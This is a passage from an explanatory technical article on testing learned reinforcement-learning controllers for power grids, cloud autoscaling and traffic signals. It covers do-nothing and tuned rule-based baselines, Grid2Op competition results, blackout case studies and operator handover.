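# When a learned controller should do nothing and hand back control

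## What a learned controller does in a control room, and who can take over from it

A learned controller is a program that runs physical equipment using a rule it learned in training, usually in a simulator. Engineers are trying them on power grids, traffic signals, cooling plant and other infrastructure, where most automation still follows rules written by hand. Both kinds of controller repeat the same loop. The program receives measurements (currents, temperatures, queue lengths), chooses one of the commands available to it and sends it to the equipment, and a little later new measurements arrive. A household thermostat does this with one sensor and one rule. In a power grid's control centre, the measurements cover every line and substation, and people on duty day and night still choose most of the commands.

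Some learned controllers send commands straight to the equipment, while others only recommend actions to an operator, who decides. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, expected the grid industry to use learned controllers as recommenders. If a recommender stops working, the operator is already in charge, but if a controller with direct access to the equipment stops, nobody is in charge until something else takes over.

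### How training produces the rule

Most learned controllers for grids come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error. Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, explain it for power engineers in a few terms. The state is a snapshot of the system: the loads, the output of the generators, which lines are connected. An action is a command available in that state. The reward is a number that a formula, written by the designers, attaches to each step. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, and in current work it is usually a neural network. Training repeats the loop over and over and adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

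r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and a step of five minutes, a penalty for a blackout eight hours away has about 38 per cent of the weight of the same penalty now.

An untrained program cannot practise on a live grid, as Kelly and colleagues point out, so it learns by trial and error in a simulator. Its policy is fitted to the situations the simulator produced, and training does not guarantee sensible commands outside them. Engineers cannot rule out bad commands by checking the policy line by line, because a neural network's rule lies in its numerical weights. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) treats this lack of transparency as a separate obstacle from performance, since a controller may do well on benchmarks and still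 give operators recommendations they cannot audit.

### Lines, limits and cascades

Grid operators have to keep three things within bounds: the heating of the lines, the voltage, and the balance between generation and consumption. They gauge that balance by the frequency of the alternating current, which is 50 hertz in Europe. Work on learned controllers has concentrated on heating. The heat in a line grows with the square of the current, so a line carrying 20 per cent too much current gives off 44 per cent more heat. The metal expands, the line sags, and in the worst case the current jumps to a tree or to the ground. Engineers express this danger as line loading (ρ), which is the current on the line divided by the most it may carry for long. Above 1 the line is overloaded, though it can usually withstand that for a while.

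Power spreads over all available paths according to their electrical resistance, so operators cannot send it down a chosen line. When one path is lost, the others pick up its share. This can cause a cascade, in which lines overload and trip (disconnect automatically) one after another, even if they all started well below their limits. For example, if three identical parallel lines are each at ρ = 0.7 and one trips, the other two rise to 1.05. If one of those also trips, the last line carries 2.1 times its limit.

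Grid operators guard against this with N-1 security, which requires the grid to stay within limits after losing any single component. The three lines would meet this requirement only if loaded to two thirds of capacity or less. An operator working to this standard, or any controller that replaces one, often has to act while nothing is visibly wrong.

Kelly and colleagues list the remedies from cheapest to most expensive: switch a line in or out, split or join the busbars at a substation, change the output of generators, disconnect customers. A busbar is the conductor inside a substation to which lines, generators and loads are attached. Most substations have at least two, and moving a line from one to the other changes the path of the power through the whole region. These switching operations are called topology actions. They cost almost nothing, but the grid that Marot and colleagues used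 in 2020 had more than 70,000 of them. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) explain in their survey, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, that finding the best one by conventional optimisation is too slow for real-time use on a large grid. A trained policy proposes an action almost at once, which is the main reason for the interest in learning here.

### Who can act, and how fast

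A learned controller would join a grid on which several other things already act, each at its own pace.

| Layer | What it can do | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relays | Disconnect a line or transformer when current or voltage passes a set limit | Milliseconds for a short circuit; a preset delay for an overload |
| Automatic regulation | Adjust generators to hold the frequency, and transformers to hold the voltage | Seconds |
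| Learned controller | Topology actions, changes to generator output | One decision every five minutes in the grid benchmarks |
| Operator | The same, and also agree measures with power plants and neighbouring grids | Minutes or longer |

The benchmarks use five minutes by convention, not because computers need that long. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that has no learned decision rule and simulates many candidate actions before each choice. It still made 99 per cent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds each.

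The operator or another program at the same level can take over rerouting power from the learned controller. A relay can't, because it can only disconnect, and neither can a regulator, because it holds a single quantity near its target. Whichever takes over has to detect the problem, work out a remedy and carry it out before the next relay opens.

That can leave very little time. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025), the official inquiry into a blackout in the western Balkans, records the sequence of failures. At 12:09:16 a 400-kilovolt line in Montenegro short-circuited through vegetation and tripped. At 12:21:33 a line between Albania and Greece did the same. The power moved onto weaker lines, and relays opened three of those within about half a minute, at overloads of roughly 20 to 30 per cent. By 12:24:28 the voltage had collapsed and Albania, Montenegro,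 most of Bosnia and Herzegovina and part of Croatia had lost supply.

The relays worked as set. On the line from Sarajevo to Piva, the delay was set to 20 minutes for a current slightly below the limit, but only 20 seconds for one 2 per cent above it. ENTSO-E's experts concluded that short delays like this one prevented the dispatchers from acting on the overloads. The dispatchers did have twelve minutes before the second trip, during which the grid was no longer N-1 secure. They had no way to see this because the automatic N-1 check ran every 15 minutes and some operators' computer models did not include the line that failed next.

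No learned controller was involved in these events, so what I say about one here is inference. A controller on a five-minute cycle would have had two or three chances to act between the two short circuits, and at most one from the second to the end. If it had passed control to an operator at 12:21:33, the operator would have taken over a grid that was going to lose three more lines in about thirty seconds.

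The separation of the European grid on 8 January 2021 involved both a fast automatic layer and a slower human one. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021) reports that the flow through a busbar coupler (the switch that joins two busbars) in the Croatian substation Ernestinovo had set off several alarms since noon. Forecasts showed no overload, and the dispatchers judged the situation stable. Soon after 14:00 the flow rose above the forecast and a permanent alarm came on. The dispatchers were still discussing what to do when the coupler tripped at 14:04:25, and a cascade then split the grid in two. Automatic regulation stabilised both halves. Generators adjusted their output, and automatic schemes in France and Italy disconnected about 1,700 megawatts of industrial load under contracts that provided for this. People took longer to reconnect the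 halves, finishing at 15:08.

A layer that takes over has to suit the system's condition at that moment as well as act quickly enough. In the Balkans in 2024, transformers with automatic tap changers reacted within seconds to hold up the voltage on the customers' side. This kept demand high, drew more from the failing high-voltage grid and pulled its voltage down further.

### The simulator and the competitions

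Much of the evidence on learned grid controllers comes from the Grid2Op software and the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions run on it. RTE, the French transmission operator, started the series in 2019, and rounds were held yearly until 2023, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026). The first grid had 14 substations and ran on an earlier simulator. Later rounds used grids of 36 and 118 substations and added planned maintenance and more wind and solar power. The 2021 round also let the controller raise an alarm to an imaginary operator. The research project AI4REALNET revived the contest in 2026, on a network of 118 buses (electrical nodes), 186 lines and 62 generators.

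A typical scenario lasts a week, or 2,016 steps of five minutes. At each step, the controller receives the state of the grid and chooses an action, and the simulator computes the new flows. The controller may simulate an action before taking it. By default, it may reconfigure only one substation and switch only one line per step, because simultaneous interventions can interact unpredictably (Fabrizio, 2025, *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*). Competition rules also make the controller wait before acting on the same equipment again, for three steps in the 2026 edition.

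The rules for overloads imitate relays. According to Grid2Op's *Parameters*, a line may by default stay above its limit for two steps. The simulator then disconnects it and keeps it out for ten steps, or 50 minutes. The 2026 edition allows three steps, but a line above twice its limit trips at once. The episode ends when the grid no longer meets all demand, for instance because a substation with customers is cut off. The controller's survival rate is the share of the period it gets through, and the competitions score each run against the result of doing nothing.

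Since 2020, many rounds have also had an opponent, a routine that disconnects heavily loaded lines at unannounced times. In the 2026 edition, each of three regions has its own opponent, which attacks on average every 32 hours for about two hours and is four times as likely to pick the most loaded line on its list as the least loaded. It starts no new attack while any line on its list is out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues use this rule in their controller, which deliberately keeps one listed line per region disconnected. In 764 test runs, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. They acknowledge that the gain depends on the rule and that a more flexible attacker could exploit the missing lines.

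The simulator is also easier to control than a real grid, in ways that matter for a handover. It manages voltage and the balance of generation by itself, as van der Sar and colleagues note, and Kelly and colleagues left protection, which works in milliseconds, out of the challenge. The Balkan blackout was a voltage collapse that took less than one simulator step. The relay on the Sarajevo line allowed 20 seconds at an overload that Grid2Op would by default tolerate for ten minutes. In most rounds a single program controls the whole grid, whereas Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026) observe in *MARL2Grid-TR* that real grid control is often decentralised. A high survival rate is therefore good evidence about how a controller handles slow congestion, but little evidence about the fast events in which a handover is hardest.

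### Four responses that are easy to confuse

Suppose a line is at ρ = 1.1 and the learned controller finds no good command. Its designers could have prepared four different responses for this case.

The controller can do nothing, which means that it leaves all settings as they are. It remains in charge and chooses again five minutes later. Meanwhile the grid keeps changing: demand may fall and relieve the line, or the line may trip. Doing nothing also does not restore the original layout. The do-nothing agent in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2019) stays in the reference topology only because it starts there. If a controller rearranges six substations and then stops acting, all six stay rearranged, and restoring them at one substation per five-minute step takes at least half an hour.

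A fallback controller, by contrast, is a simpler and better understood program that replaces the learned one and keeps sending commands. The winning entry of the 2021 competition, as van der Sar and colleagues describe it, had something close to this in its emergency module. When switching could not clear an overload, the module tried changing generator output, and if the grid was still in danger of failing at the next step, it simulated whether disconnecting a line would help. Krame Kadurha and colleagues use a threshold to choose between doing nothing and falling back. When no candidate action improves on doing nothing, their controller does nothing if the forecast peak loading is below 1.2. At 1.2 or above, it takes the first action on a list of last resorts that survives a short simulation.

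Moving to a safe state means bringing the system into a condition where it can remain, without further commands, until help arrives. How hard that is depends on the system. AI4REALNET's *AI Competitions* covers railways, air traffic and power grids. A train can stop on the track, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air, and stopping a grid means a blackout. The closest a grid can come to a safe state is an N-1 secure arrangement with some margin, which lasts only as long as demand and weather stay within that margin. Papers on the competitions use "safe state" more loosely, for a grid whose lines are lightly loaded at the moment. The three parallel lines at ρ = 0.7 would meet this looser definition but not the stricter one.

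The last possibility is to call a human operator. In the 2021 competition, the controller earned points for an alarm that came early enough before a failure and identified the right part of the grid, and an attention budget limited how often it could raise one. The alarm itself does not reduce the load on the overloaded line. Until the operator understands the situation and sends a command, the grid depends on whatever action the designers paired with the alarm. If they paired none, the effect is the same as choosing the do-nothing action while the relay's delay runs out.

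## Test the controller against doing nothing: power grids

Before a learned controller gets access to a grid, its designers should know how long the grid would last without it. To find out, they run a simulator through a set of scenarios, choose the do-nothing action at every step and record when each blackout occurs. This baseline needs no training or tuning. They then run the learned controller through the same scenarios with the same random seeds, the starting numbers from which the simulator generates chance events such as line failures. If the controller does not keep the grid running longer than the baseline does, the grid is better off without it.

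A controller can do much worse than doing nothing, because a wrong switching action can overload a grid that was running safely. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) let a program pick actions at random on a 14-substation grid. The grid lasted 1.6 steps on average, or about eight minutes.

Outlasting the do-nothing baseline shows that intervening helps, but hand-written rules might have done as well as the learned controller. To show that training helps, the comparison also has to include a good rule-based controller, usually a greedy one. The greedy controller acts only when a line's loading passes a set threshold. It then simulates each action on a shortlist and picks the one with the lowest predicted peak loading. Any control room that can run a learned controller alongside a simulator could run this one instead.

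Controllers tested with the same seeds can still face different numbers of attacks. In the 764 local test runs of Krame Kadurha and colleagues, the seeds fixed the opponent's schedule, but the number of attacks also depended on which lines each controller kept in service. The do-nothing baseline faced 1,226 attacks, while a controller that only reconnects lines faced 3,513. A fair report includes these counts alongside the survival figures.

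### The competition scale

The 2020 competition built the do-nothing baseline into its scoring. The organisers added up the operating cost of each run, including the cost of any blackout, and converted it to a scale with four fixed points:

- −100 for a blackout at the very start
- 0 for the result of doing nothing
- 80 for completing the scenario
- 100 for completing it and also cutting the operating cost as far as possible

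The final score was the average over 24 week-long scenarios, two from each month of the year. An entry that needed more than 30 minutes of computing scored −100.

A controller scores 0 if it keeps the grid running only as long as doing nothing would, and a grid left alone usually runs for some time. Van der Sar and colleagues found that the 14-substation grid, left alone and without an opponent, lasted 20.9 per cent of a 28-day scenario, or almost six days. The survival time that corresponds to a score of 0 also varies by scenario, and might be three hours in one week and three days in another.

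Averages on this scale are also ambiguous, which matters when deciding whether to run a controller. A controller could average 40 by completing half the scenarios and matching the baseline in the rest, or by getting partway through all of them and completing none.

Marot and colleagues later judged the scale too harsh around zero, where a controller could lose up to 20 points by failing a few steps earlier than the baseline. They also reported that no entry earned any of the last 20 points, which were for saving energy, so in practice the maximum score was 80.

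The 2026 edition changed the formula so that the operating score counts for 80 per cent of the total and the share of available renewable energy used counts for the rest. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller completed 184 of 208 scenarios in the validation phase and scored 72.93. In the final test it completed 189 of 208 but scored only 64.39, and they have not yet isolated the cause. Comparing scores across editions, or even across test sets, is unwise without also considering how many scenarios were completed.

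### What rules achieved in 2020

The 2020 results already gave reason to ask what learning adds. One track used a 36-substation grid with an opponent, and the other used a 118-substation grid with a changing share of renewable power. The organisers' rule-based expert system scored about 25. About 15 entrants beat that score on the smaller grid, and about half as many did on the larger one. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks with learned controllers, scoring 59.26 and 51.06.

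On the larger grid, however, an entry with no learning came second. It worked through an ordered list of 200 switching actions in the simulator and scored 49.32, less than two points behind Baidu. A similar entry came fifth on the smaller grid with 41.38, almost 18 points behind Baidu, so learning may have helped more on that track.

One possible reason is that some problems need several switching actions in a row. A greedy controller judges each action by the loading it produces at the next step, so it rejects actions that only help later. Marot and colleagues describe a December scenario in which the opponent disabled a very high-voltage line at six in the morning. Baidu's controller kept the grid running by taking 20 actions over four hours, some in combinations of three to five that Marot and colleagues considered too deep for human operators to study. It then failed to keep the grid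 running after a later attack that they thought a person could most probably have handled.

The top ten entries on each track all simulated actions before taking them. The leaderboards therefore compared rule-based and learned controllers that both used simulation, and don't show how a learned policy would have performed without that check.

### A rule-based controller catches up

The runner-up on the smaller grid, a team from Huawei, had published both a rule-based and a learned controller. In the team's own results, the learned controller was well ahead, 52.42 points to 44.69. In *Managing power grids through topology actions*, Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023) asked what would happen if someone put more work into the rules.

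As long as every line is below ρ = 0.9, Huawei's greedy rule-based controller does nothing except reconnect lines that are out. Otherwise, it simulates 208 switching actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted peak loading. Huawei chose these 208 by trying all 66,918 possible actions in many stressed situations and keeping those that were most often the best.

Lehna and colleagues made two additions. The first is an N-1 check. The controller simulates each candidate action a together with the loss of each line l on a watch list, and chooses the action whose worst case is mildest:

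a* = argminₐ maxₗ ρ̂(a, l)

Here ρ̂(a, l) is the predicted peak loading anywhere on the grid after taking action a and losing line l. A search on this principle yielded 300 more candidate actions. The second addition returns the grid to its original topology. When the peak loading is below 0.8, the controller simulates restoring each substation that differs from its original layout, and does so if the result is better than leaving the grid as it is.

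They then trained a hybrid controller with the same additions. They first trained its neural network to imitate the improved rule-based controller, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Above the threshold, the network ranks all 508 actions, and the program goes down the list until it finds a suitable one. Hand-written rules still reconnect lines and restore the topology.

Six controllers ran the 24 scenarios of the 2020 competition with 30 different seeds:

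| Controller | Mean score | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Older expert system | 26.45 | 4.52 |
| Original rule-based controller | 38.44 | 4.19 |
| The same with N-1 checks | 41.88 | 4.11 |
| The same with N-1 checks and return to the original topology | 48.90 | 4.67 |
| Learned hybrid with both additions | 49.12 | 4.08 |

The two additions raised the rule-based score by ten and a half points, or 27 per cent, and the return to the original topology accounts for about seven of those points. The learned hybrid scored another 0.22 points higher, with a p-value of 0.85, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 85 per cent of the time if the two controllers were equally good. The published spreads give a 95 per cent interval of roughly −2 to +2.5 points for the difference, so either controller could be slightly better, but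 a large advantage is very unlikely.

The learned hybrid that Lehna and colleagues tested beat the original rule-based controller by almost 11 points, but nearly all of that lead came from two rules that need no training. If they had compared the hybrid only with the original controller, most readers would have credited the lead to learning.

Scores also vary by more than four points from seed to seed, even though each is an average over 24 scenarios. If two equally good controllers each ran once, with independent luck, a gap of six points between them would be ordinary, and that is more than the 5.5 points between second and fifth place on the smaller grid in 2020.

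The learned hybrid did need clearly less computing time. The rule-based controller tried its 300 N-1 actions first and then the older ones, while the network's ranking usually led to a suitable action sooner. How much this matters depends on the grid. With five minutes per decision and a few hundred candidates, it may not matter at all. But N-1 checks multiply the work, and checking 300 actions against a watch list of ten lines already takes 3,000 simulated power flows for a single decision.

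### How much comes from learning, and how much from simulation

A similar question applies to *Learning to Run Power Networks*, which compares a wide range of methods on the 14-substation grid. Each scenario lasts 8,064 steps, or 28 days. DQN (deep Q-network) learns to estimate the long-term value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly, in small steps. Tree search simulates many possible sequences of actions before each decision, as AlphaZero does when playing board games.

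| Controller | Average steps survived | In days |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 89 | 0.3 |
| Do nothing | 847 | 2.9 |
| PPO, changing generator output | 1,670 | 5.8 |
| PPO, switching actions | 3,250 | 11.3 |
| PPO, switching actions, after imitation training | 4,130 | 14.3 |
| PPO, tuned and combined with rules | 7,403 | 25.7 |
| Tree search without a learned guide | 7,220 | 25.1 |
| Tree search with a simple reward | 7,937 | 27.6 |

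The DQN controller kept the grid running for 89 steps, or about seven and a half hours, while doing nothing would have kept it running for almost three days. Without the do-nothing row, a reader could mistake the DQN's result for a modest start.

The four PPO results range from 1,670 to 7,403 steps. The strongest version had a better reward function and supporting rules, so the learning algorithm explains little of its lead over the others. Changing the reward also improved tree search. The controller survived 7,486 steps with the original reward, which combined line loading with the number of disconnected lines, and 7,937 steps with a reward of 1 for every step on which the grid was still running and 0 otherwise.

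The most telling result is that tree search survived 7,220 steps without a learned guide. In the AlphaZero design, a neural network selects which actions the search explores first. Adding such a network and a hand-written estimate of how good each simulated state is raised survival by only 30 steps, to 7,250, and required many more training steps. The unguided version isn't entirely free of learning, though, since it appears to have trained a network to imitate what the search found. Its result also shouldn't be compared with the 7,937, because the two used different rewards. *Learning to Run Power Networks* suggests that search and physics-based rules may contribute more than the learned policy.

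The comparison may also favor the learned controllers because their rows show peak performance, the best point reached during training, averaged over four runs for the strongest controllers. The do-nothing baseline involves no training, so it has no best point to pick.

Van der Sar and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison on the same type of grid. They gave a greedy controller and a PPO controller the same 133 actions, the same threshold of ρ = 0.95 and the same rule for reconnecting lines. The greedy controller simulated every action before choosing, while PPO chose directly from its network. Without an opponent, the greedy controller completed every scenario. PPO completed 79 per cent of them and survived 87 per cent of all steps, but it needed only 2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 370 for the greedy controller.

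The result changed completely once an opponent started disconnecting lines. The do-nothing baseline survived 1.9 per cent of the steps, the greedy controller 9.0 per cent and the best PPO version 5.7 per cent, and none of them completed a single scenario. The greedy controller lasted almost five times as long as the baseline but was still useless, so a large ratio to the baseline can be misleading when the baseline is close to zero.

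Krame Kadurha and colleagues built a controller for the 118-substation grid with no learned decision rule. In earlier versions, they tried adding learned parts in three places. A network that proposed extra actions improved the score by less than their test could detect. One that ranked the candidate actions tied with the hand-written ranking, and one that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. They also trained models to predict which candidates would still be safe 40 to 200 steps later. These models scored 0.57 to 0.61 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They caution that their results apply to the models they tried, not to learned control in general.

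These experiments suggest that most of the gain over doing nothing comes from simulating actions before taking them and from a few good rules. The most reliable benefit of learning is speed. Baidu's 2020 result is the best evidence that learning can add more, at least where long sequences of actions matter.

The benchmarks probably overstate how well simulation would work on a real grid, though. In Grid2Op, the simulator that the controller consults relies on forecasts of supply and demand and cannot predict the opponent's attacks, but it has the same model of the grid as the simulator that decides whether the controller survives. In a real control room, the model may not match the grid. Before the Balkan blackout of 2024, some operators' models did not include the line that failed next, so a greedy controller relying on such a model would have checked its actions against a grid without that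 line. A learned controller trained on that model would have had the same gap, so this doesn't favor learning, but it is a reason to expect both kinds of controller to do worse on a real grid than in the benchmarks.

### Larger grids, and where learned controllers win

Learned controllers now easily beat the do-nothing baseline on the small grid. In *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control*, Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer (2026) trained PPO controllers with eleven different representations of the grid. On scenarios not used in training, the average controller of each type survived between 94 and 99 per cent of the steps, and all eleven types did far better than doing nothing. The test didn't include a greedy controller, so it doesn't show whether rules would have done as well.

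Standard algorithms succeed less consistently on more demanding tasks. *RL2Grid* (2025) reports that popular methods struggled until its developers added hand-written rules, such as staying idle while the grid is safe. Marchesini and colleagues found that current methods also struggle when several learned controllers share a grid.

Dogoulis and Cordy provide the clearest recent case for learning over exhaustive simulation. They trained a neural network to predict the peak loading after each possible action. When the grid is under stress, the network selects a few hundred promising actions, and a PPO policy chooses among them. On the 14-substation grid, both this controller and the greedy one completed every test scenario, but the learned controller took about a sixth of the time per step. On the 36-substation grid, with almost 67,000 possible actions, it earned 94.6 per cent of the greedy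 controller's reward and took 0.9 milliseconds per step, compared with the greedy controller's 184. It also lasted 28 per cent longer than plain PPO.

On the 118-substation grid with an opponent, plain PPO survived 113 of 2,017 steps and the new controller 435, but a specialised controller called LJN survived 718, which is still only two and a half days of a seven-day scenario. LJN was restricted to switching actions in this test and descends from a winning entry of 2023. Its lead isn't purely a win for rules over learning, because *Learning to Run Power Networks* lists La Javaness, the company behind LJN, among the 2023 winners that used versions of PPO.

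The comparison uses five test scenarios and has no do-nothing row, so the lower figures are hard to interpret. On the related 118-substation grid of the 2026 competition, doing nothing completed 152 of Krame Kadurha and colleagues' 764 week-long runs. Those runs alone bring the do-nothing average to at least 400 steps. The two settings differ, so the learned controller's 435 steps may still be better than doing nothing, but a reader cannot assume that they are.

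Krame Kadurha and colleagues' own controller beat doing nothing by the largest margin on a grid of this size, completing 706 of the 764 runs. It still completed 679 when it did not deliberately disconnect lines to prevent attacks.

Two simpler controllers in the same test did worse than doing nothing. The one that only reconnects lines completed 92 runs. OptimCVXPY, a published optimiser that adjusts generators, storage and renewable output, completed 70. Most of its failures came from commands that the generators could not carry out. But when the full controller used the same optimiser and simulated each proposal first, the optimiser added 75 completed runs.

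A simple rule can also do well in one year and badly in another, so one such rule is not enough as a reference. In 2020, a controller that only reconnected lines scored 10.76 points on the track with an opponent and 25.75 in an earlier round without one, beating doing nothing in both. In 2026, any reconnection could reopen a region to attack, and the same approach scored below the baseline.

None of these 2025 and 2026 tests shows a learned controller clearly outlasting the best non-learning alternative on a grid with 118 substations. None of them compares the strongest of both kinds on the same scenarios, so whether a learned controller can last longer is still an open question.

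### Reading a table of results

People judging a controller usually get a table like the ones above, often with the new method in the bottom row. Each check below takes a few minutes.

1. Find the do-nothing row, and compare controllers only within that table. On 14 substations, *Learning to Run Power Networks* has the baseline surviving 10.5 per cent of the steps and van der Sar and colleagues have it at 20.9 per cent. Doing nothing leaves no room for skill, so the scenarios or settings must differ. If the row is missing, ask for it, since it costs almost nothing to produce.

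2. Ask how much work went into the rule-based controller. It should have the same list of actions and the same threshold as the learned one, and it should also reconnect lines and restore the original topology. If the designers searched through many settings for their own method and took the baseline as published, part of the difference measures their effort.

3. Check which scenarios the designers used for tuning. One team in 2020 did best among the openly shared entries during development and then lost 10 points on the hidden test set. Krame Kadurha and colleagues evaluated 14 versions of their controller on the validation scenarios before the final test, so the final figure is the one to quote.

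4. Find out which controllers may consult the simulator, how often, and how long a decision takes. A learned policy acting alone against a greedy controller with a simulator is a fair test of speed. To isolate the value of learning, both need the same access.

5. Count the seeds, and look for runs that are missing. Degenkolb and colleagues trained each type of controller five times, but two runs of one type failed numerically, and its average of 95.2 per cent of scenarios completed covers only the other three. They say so openly. For research on representations this is acceptable, but a buyer should count a failed training run as a failure. The software version matters too: Huawei's original learned controller did so poorly on a newer version of Grid2Op, on all 30 seeds, that Lehna and colleagues left it out.

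6. Prefer paired results to two separate averages. When Krame Kadurha and colleagues removed one part of their controller, they counted the scenarios that it then lost and those that it gained. Removing their dispatch program, which adjusts generators, lost 43 and gained 19, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.003). Removing a method for choosing lines to open lost 8 and gained 4, which could easily be luck (p = 0.39).

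7. Look at the size of the grid and at whether the test can still separate good controllers from very good ones. On 14 substations without an opponent, a greedy controller already completes everything. Success there says little about 118 substations, as Dogoulis and Cordy's results show.

8. Ask for the hard scenarios separately. On the 36-substation track in 2020, no entry completed nine of the 24 scenarios, and almost all of these were in winter, when demand is higher. Lehna and colleagues saw the same pattern, and their two best controllers each completed only four scenarios on every seed. On the other track, three scenarios began with so many overloads that Marot and colleagues thought them impossible to save.

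For the last check, it helps to sort the scenarios by whether the grid survives when the controller does nothing. Some weeks are so hard that every controller fails, and these add nothing to the comparison. Weeks in which doing nothing fails but at least one controller succeeds show how much a controller can help. In the remaining weeks, the grid would have survived without intervention, so the controller caused any blackout that occurred. An average score can hide these blackouts because it also counts the ones the controller prevented in other weeks. A grid operator should first ask for the number of blackouts the controller caused, which is not in any of the tables above.

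## Test it against well-tuned rules: traffic, buildings, water and computing

On power grids, a carefully improved greedy rule scored about as well as a learned controller with the same improvements. Grids are unusual, however, because they offer tens of thousands of switching actions and a simulator can check a shortlist before each decision. Traffic signals, cooling plants, sewers and computer clusters offer fewer commands, and many already run on rules with only one or two adjustable numbers. This makes a fair comparison easier to set up but also easier to spoil, because one badly chosen number in the rule can make almost any learned controller look good.

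### Computing: six algorithms against one formula

An online service usually runs as several identical copies, called replicas. Software such as Kubernetes starts more replicas when traffic grows and shuts some down when it falls. Too few replicas slow the service, and too many waste money. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLScale-Bench, a benchmark for this scaling task.

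Their rule is the standard Kubernetes formula with a target utilisation of 70 per cent:

new replicas = current replicas × processor utilisation ÷ 70, rounded up

The result has to stay between 1 and 10. Three replicas running at 90 per cent give 3.86, so the rule starts a fourth.

The benchmark compared six learning algorithms with this formula. PPO, DQN and A2C choose one of five commands, ranging from removing two replicas to adding two. SAC, TD3 and DDPG produce a number between −1 and 1, which the benchmark converts into one of the same five commands. All six used the same network size and reward, and trained for 50,000 steps on one kind of traffic, a random walk. Zhang and colleagues then ran every controller on six kinds of traffic with five seeds each. Each run simulated an hour, with a decision every 15 seconds. A violation meant that more than 5 per cent of responses took over half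 a second or more than 5 per cent of requests failed.

The rule was cheaper than every learned controller except DDPG, which left the service unusable on most kinds of traffic. PPO and SAC were the strongest of the others:

| Traffic | Violations: rule | Violations: PPO | Violations: SAC | Extra cost of PPO | Extra cost of SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41% | 64% |
| Regular waves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36% | 60% |
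| Steady rise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18% | 30% |
| Random walk (used in training) | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 13% | 28% |
| Random bursts | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 | 24% | 48% |
| One sudden tripling | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 | 43% | 86% |

On the three predictable kinds of traffic, learning added cost and brought no benefit. On random bursts, PPO cut violations by 54 per cent and SAC by 73 per cent. When traffic suddenly tripled, the rule had the fewest violations, although Zhang and colleagues list this among the cases where learning helps. The violation counts are useful only for comparing controllers, since some exceed the 240 decisions in a run.

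Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain on bursts to learned controllers adding replicas in advance. This seems doubtful, because the bursts start at random times and the controllers receive only current measurements. PPO and SAC also ran more replicas than the rule on every kind of traffic, so at least part of the protection probably came from spare capacity. Lowering the rule's target from 70 to about 57 per cent would also add spare capacity, at roughly the same cost as PPO, but nobody has tested how many violations would remain. The 70 per cent target is a common production setting that Zhang and colleagues did not tune to this traffic.

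### A controller that learned to do nothing

In all five training runs, DDPG learned to keep a single replica running regardless of traffic. On constant traffic, this cost half as much as the rule and caused 0.9 violations, so a buyer who saw only that test would have picked it. But it caused 989 violations on steadily rising traffic and 792 on the random-walk traffic it had trained on.

The likely cause is how the benchmark converts DDPG's output into a command. It divides the range from −1 to 1 into five intervals. While the output stays within one interval, the command and the reward don't change, so training gets almost no information about which way to adjust the output. At the border between two intervals, a tiny change in output switches the command and the reward jumps. SAC had the same problem, but it explores more randomly, which partly made up for it. Zhang and colleagues add that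 50,000 steps may have been too few for this family of algorithms.

TD3 seems to have failed in a similar way. Its average costs and violations are what we would expect if three of its five runs had stuck at one replica and the other two had stuck close to the maximum of ten, with none of them controlling the number of replicas.

RLScale-Bench doesn't include a do-nothing baseline, but DDPG's results happen to serve as one. Always running three replicas would be a second useful baseline, because a learned controller that can't beat a well-chosen constant hasn't learned to respond to traffic. Three is about the most that the rule used on average.

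### Traffic signals: the setting that decided the comparison

The simplest traffic signal uses fixed-time control, which gives each direction a green light of preset length in a preset order. Max-pressure control responds to queues. For each phase (a set of movements that can safely have green together), it counts the vehicles waiting at the junction and subtracts those already queuing on the roads they would take next. The difference is the phase's pressure, and the phase with the highest pressure gets the green light. Suppose 12 cars are waiting north–south with 4 queuing on the road ahead, and 9 are waiting east–west with a clear road ahead. The pressures are 8 and 9, so east–west goes first, although its queue is shorter. Under certain conditions, this rule provably serves as much traffic as any controller could.

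In *LightSim*, Su and Deng (2026) compared both rules with learned controllers on one simulated intersection. The score is minus the total queue on the incoming roads, averaged over steps, so values closer to zero are better. They also ran a more realistic version with random arrivals and drivers who take two seconds to start moving.

| Controller | Idealised traffic | More realistic traffic |
|---|---|---|
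| Max-pressure, at least 5 seconds of green | −24.60 | not reported |
| Fixed-time, 30 seconds each way | −13.94 | −15.64 |
| Max-pressure, at least 15 seconds of green | −7.90 | −11.27 |
| PPO | −6.89 | −10.96 |
| DQN | −5.23 | −8.89 |

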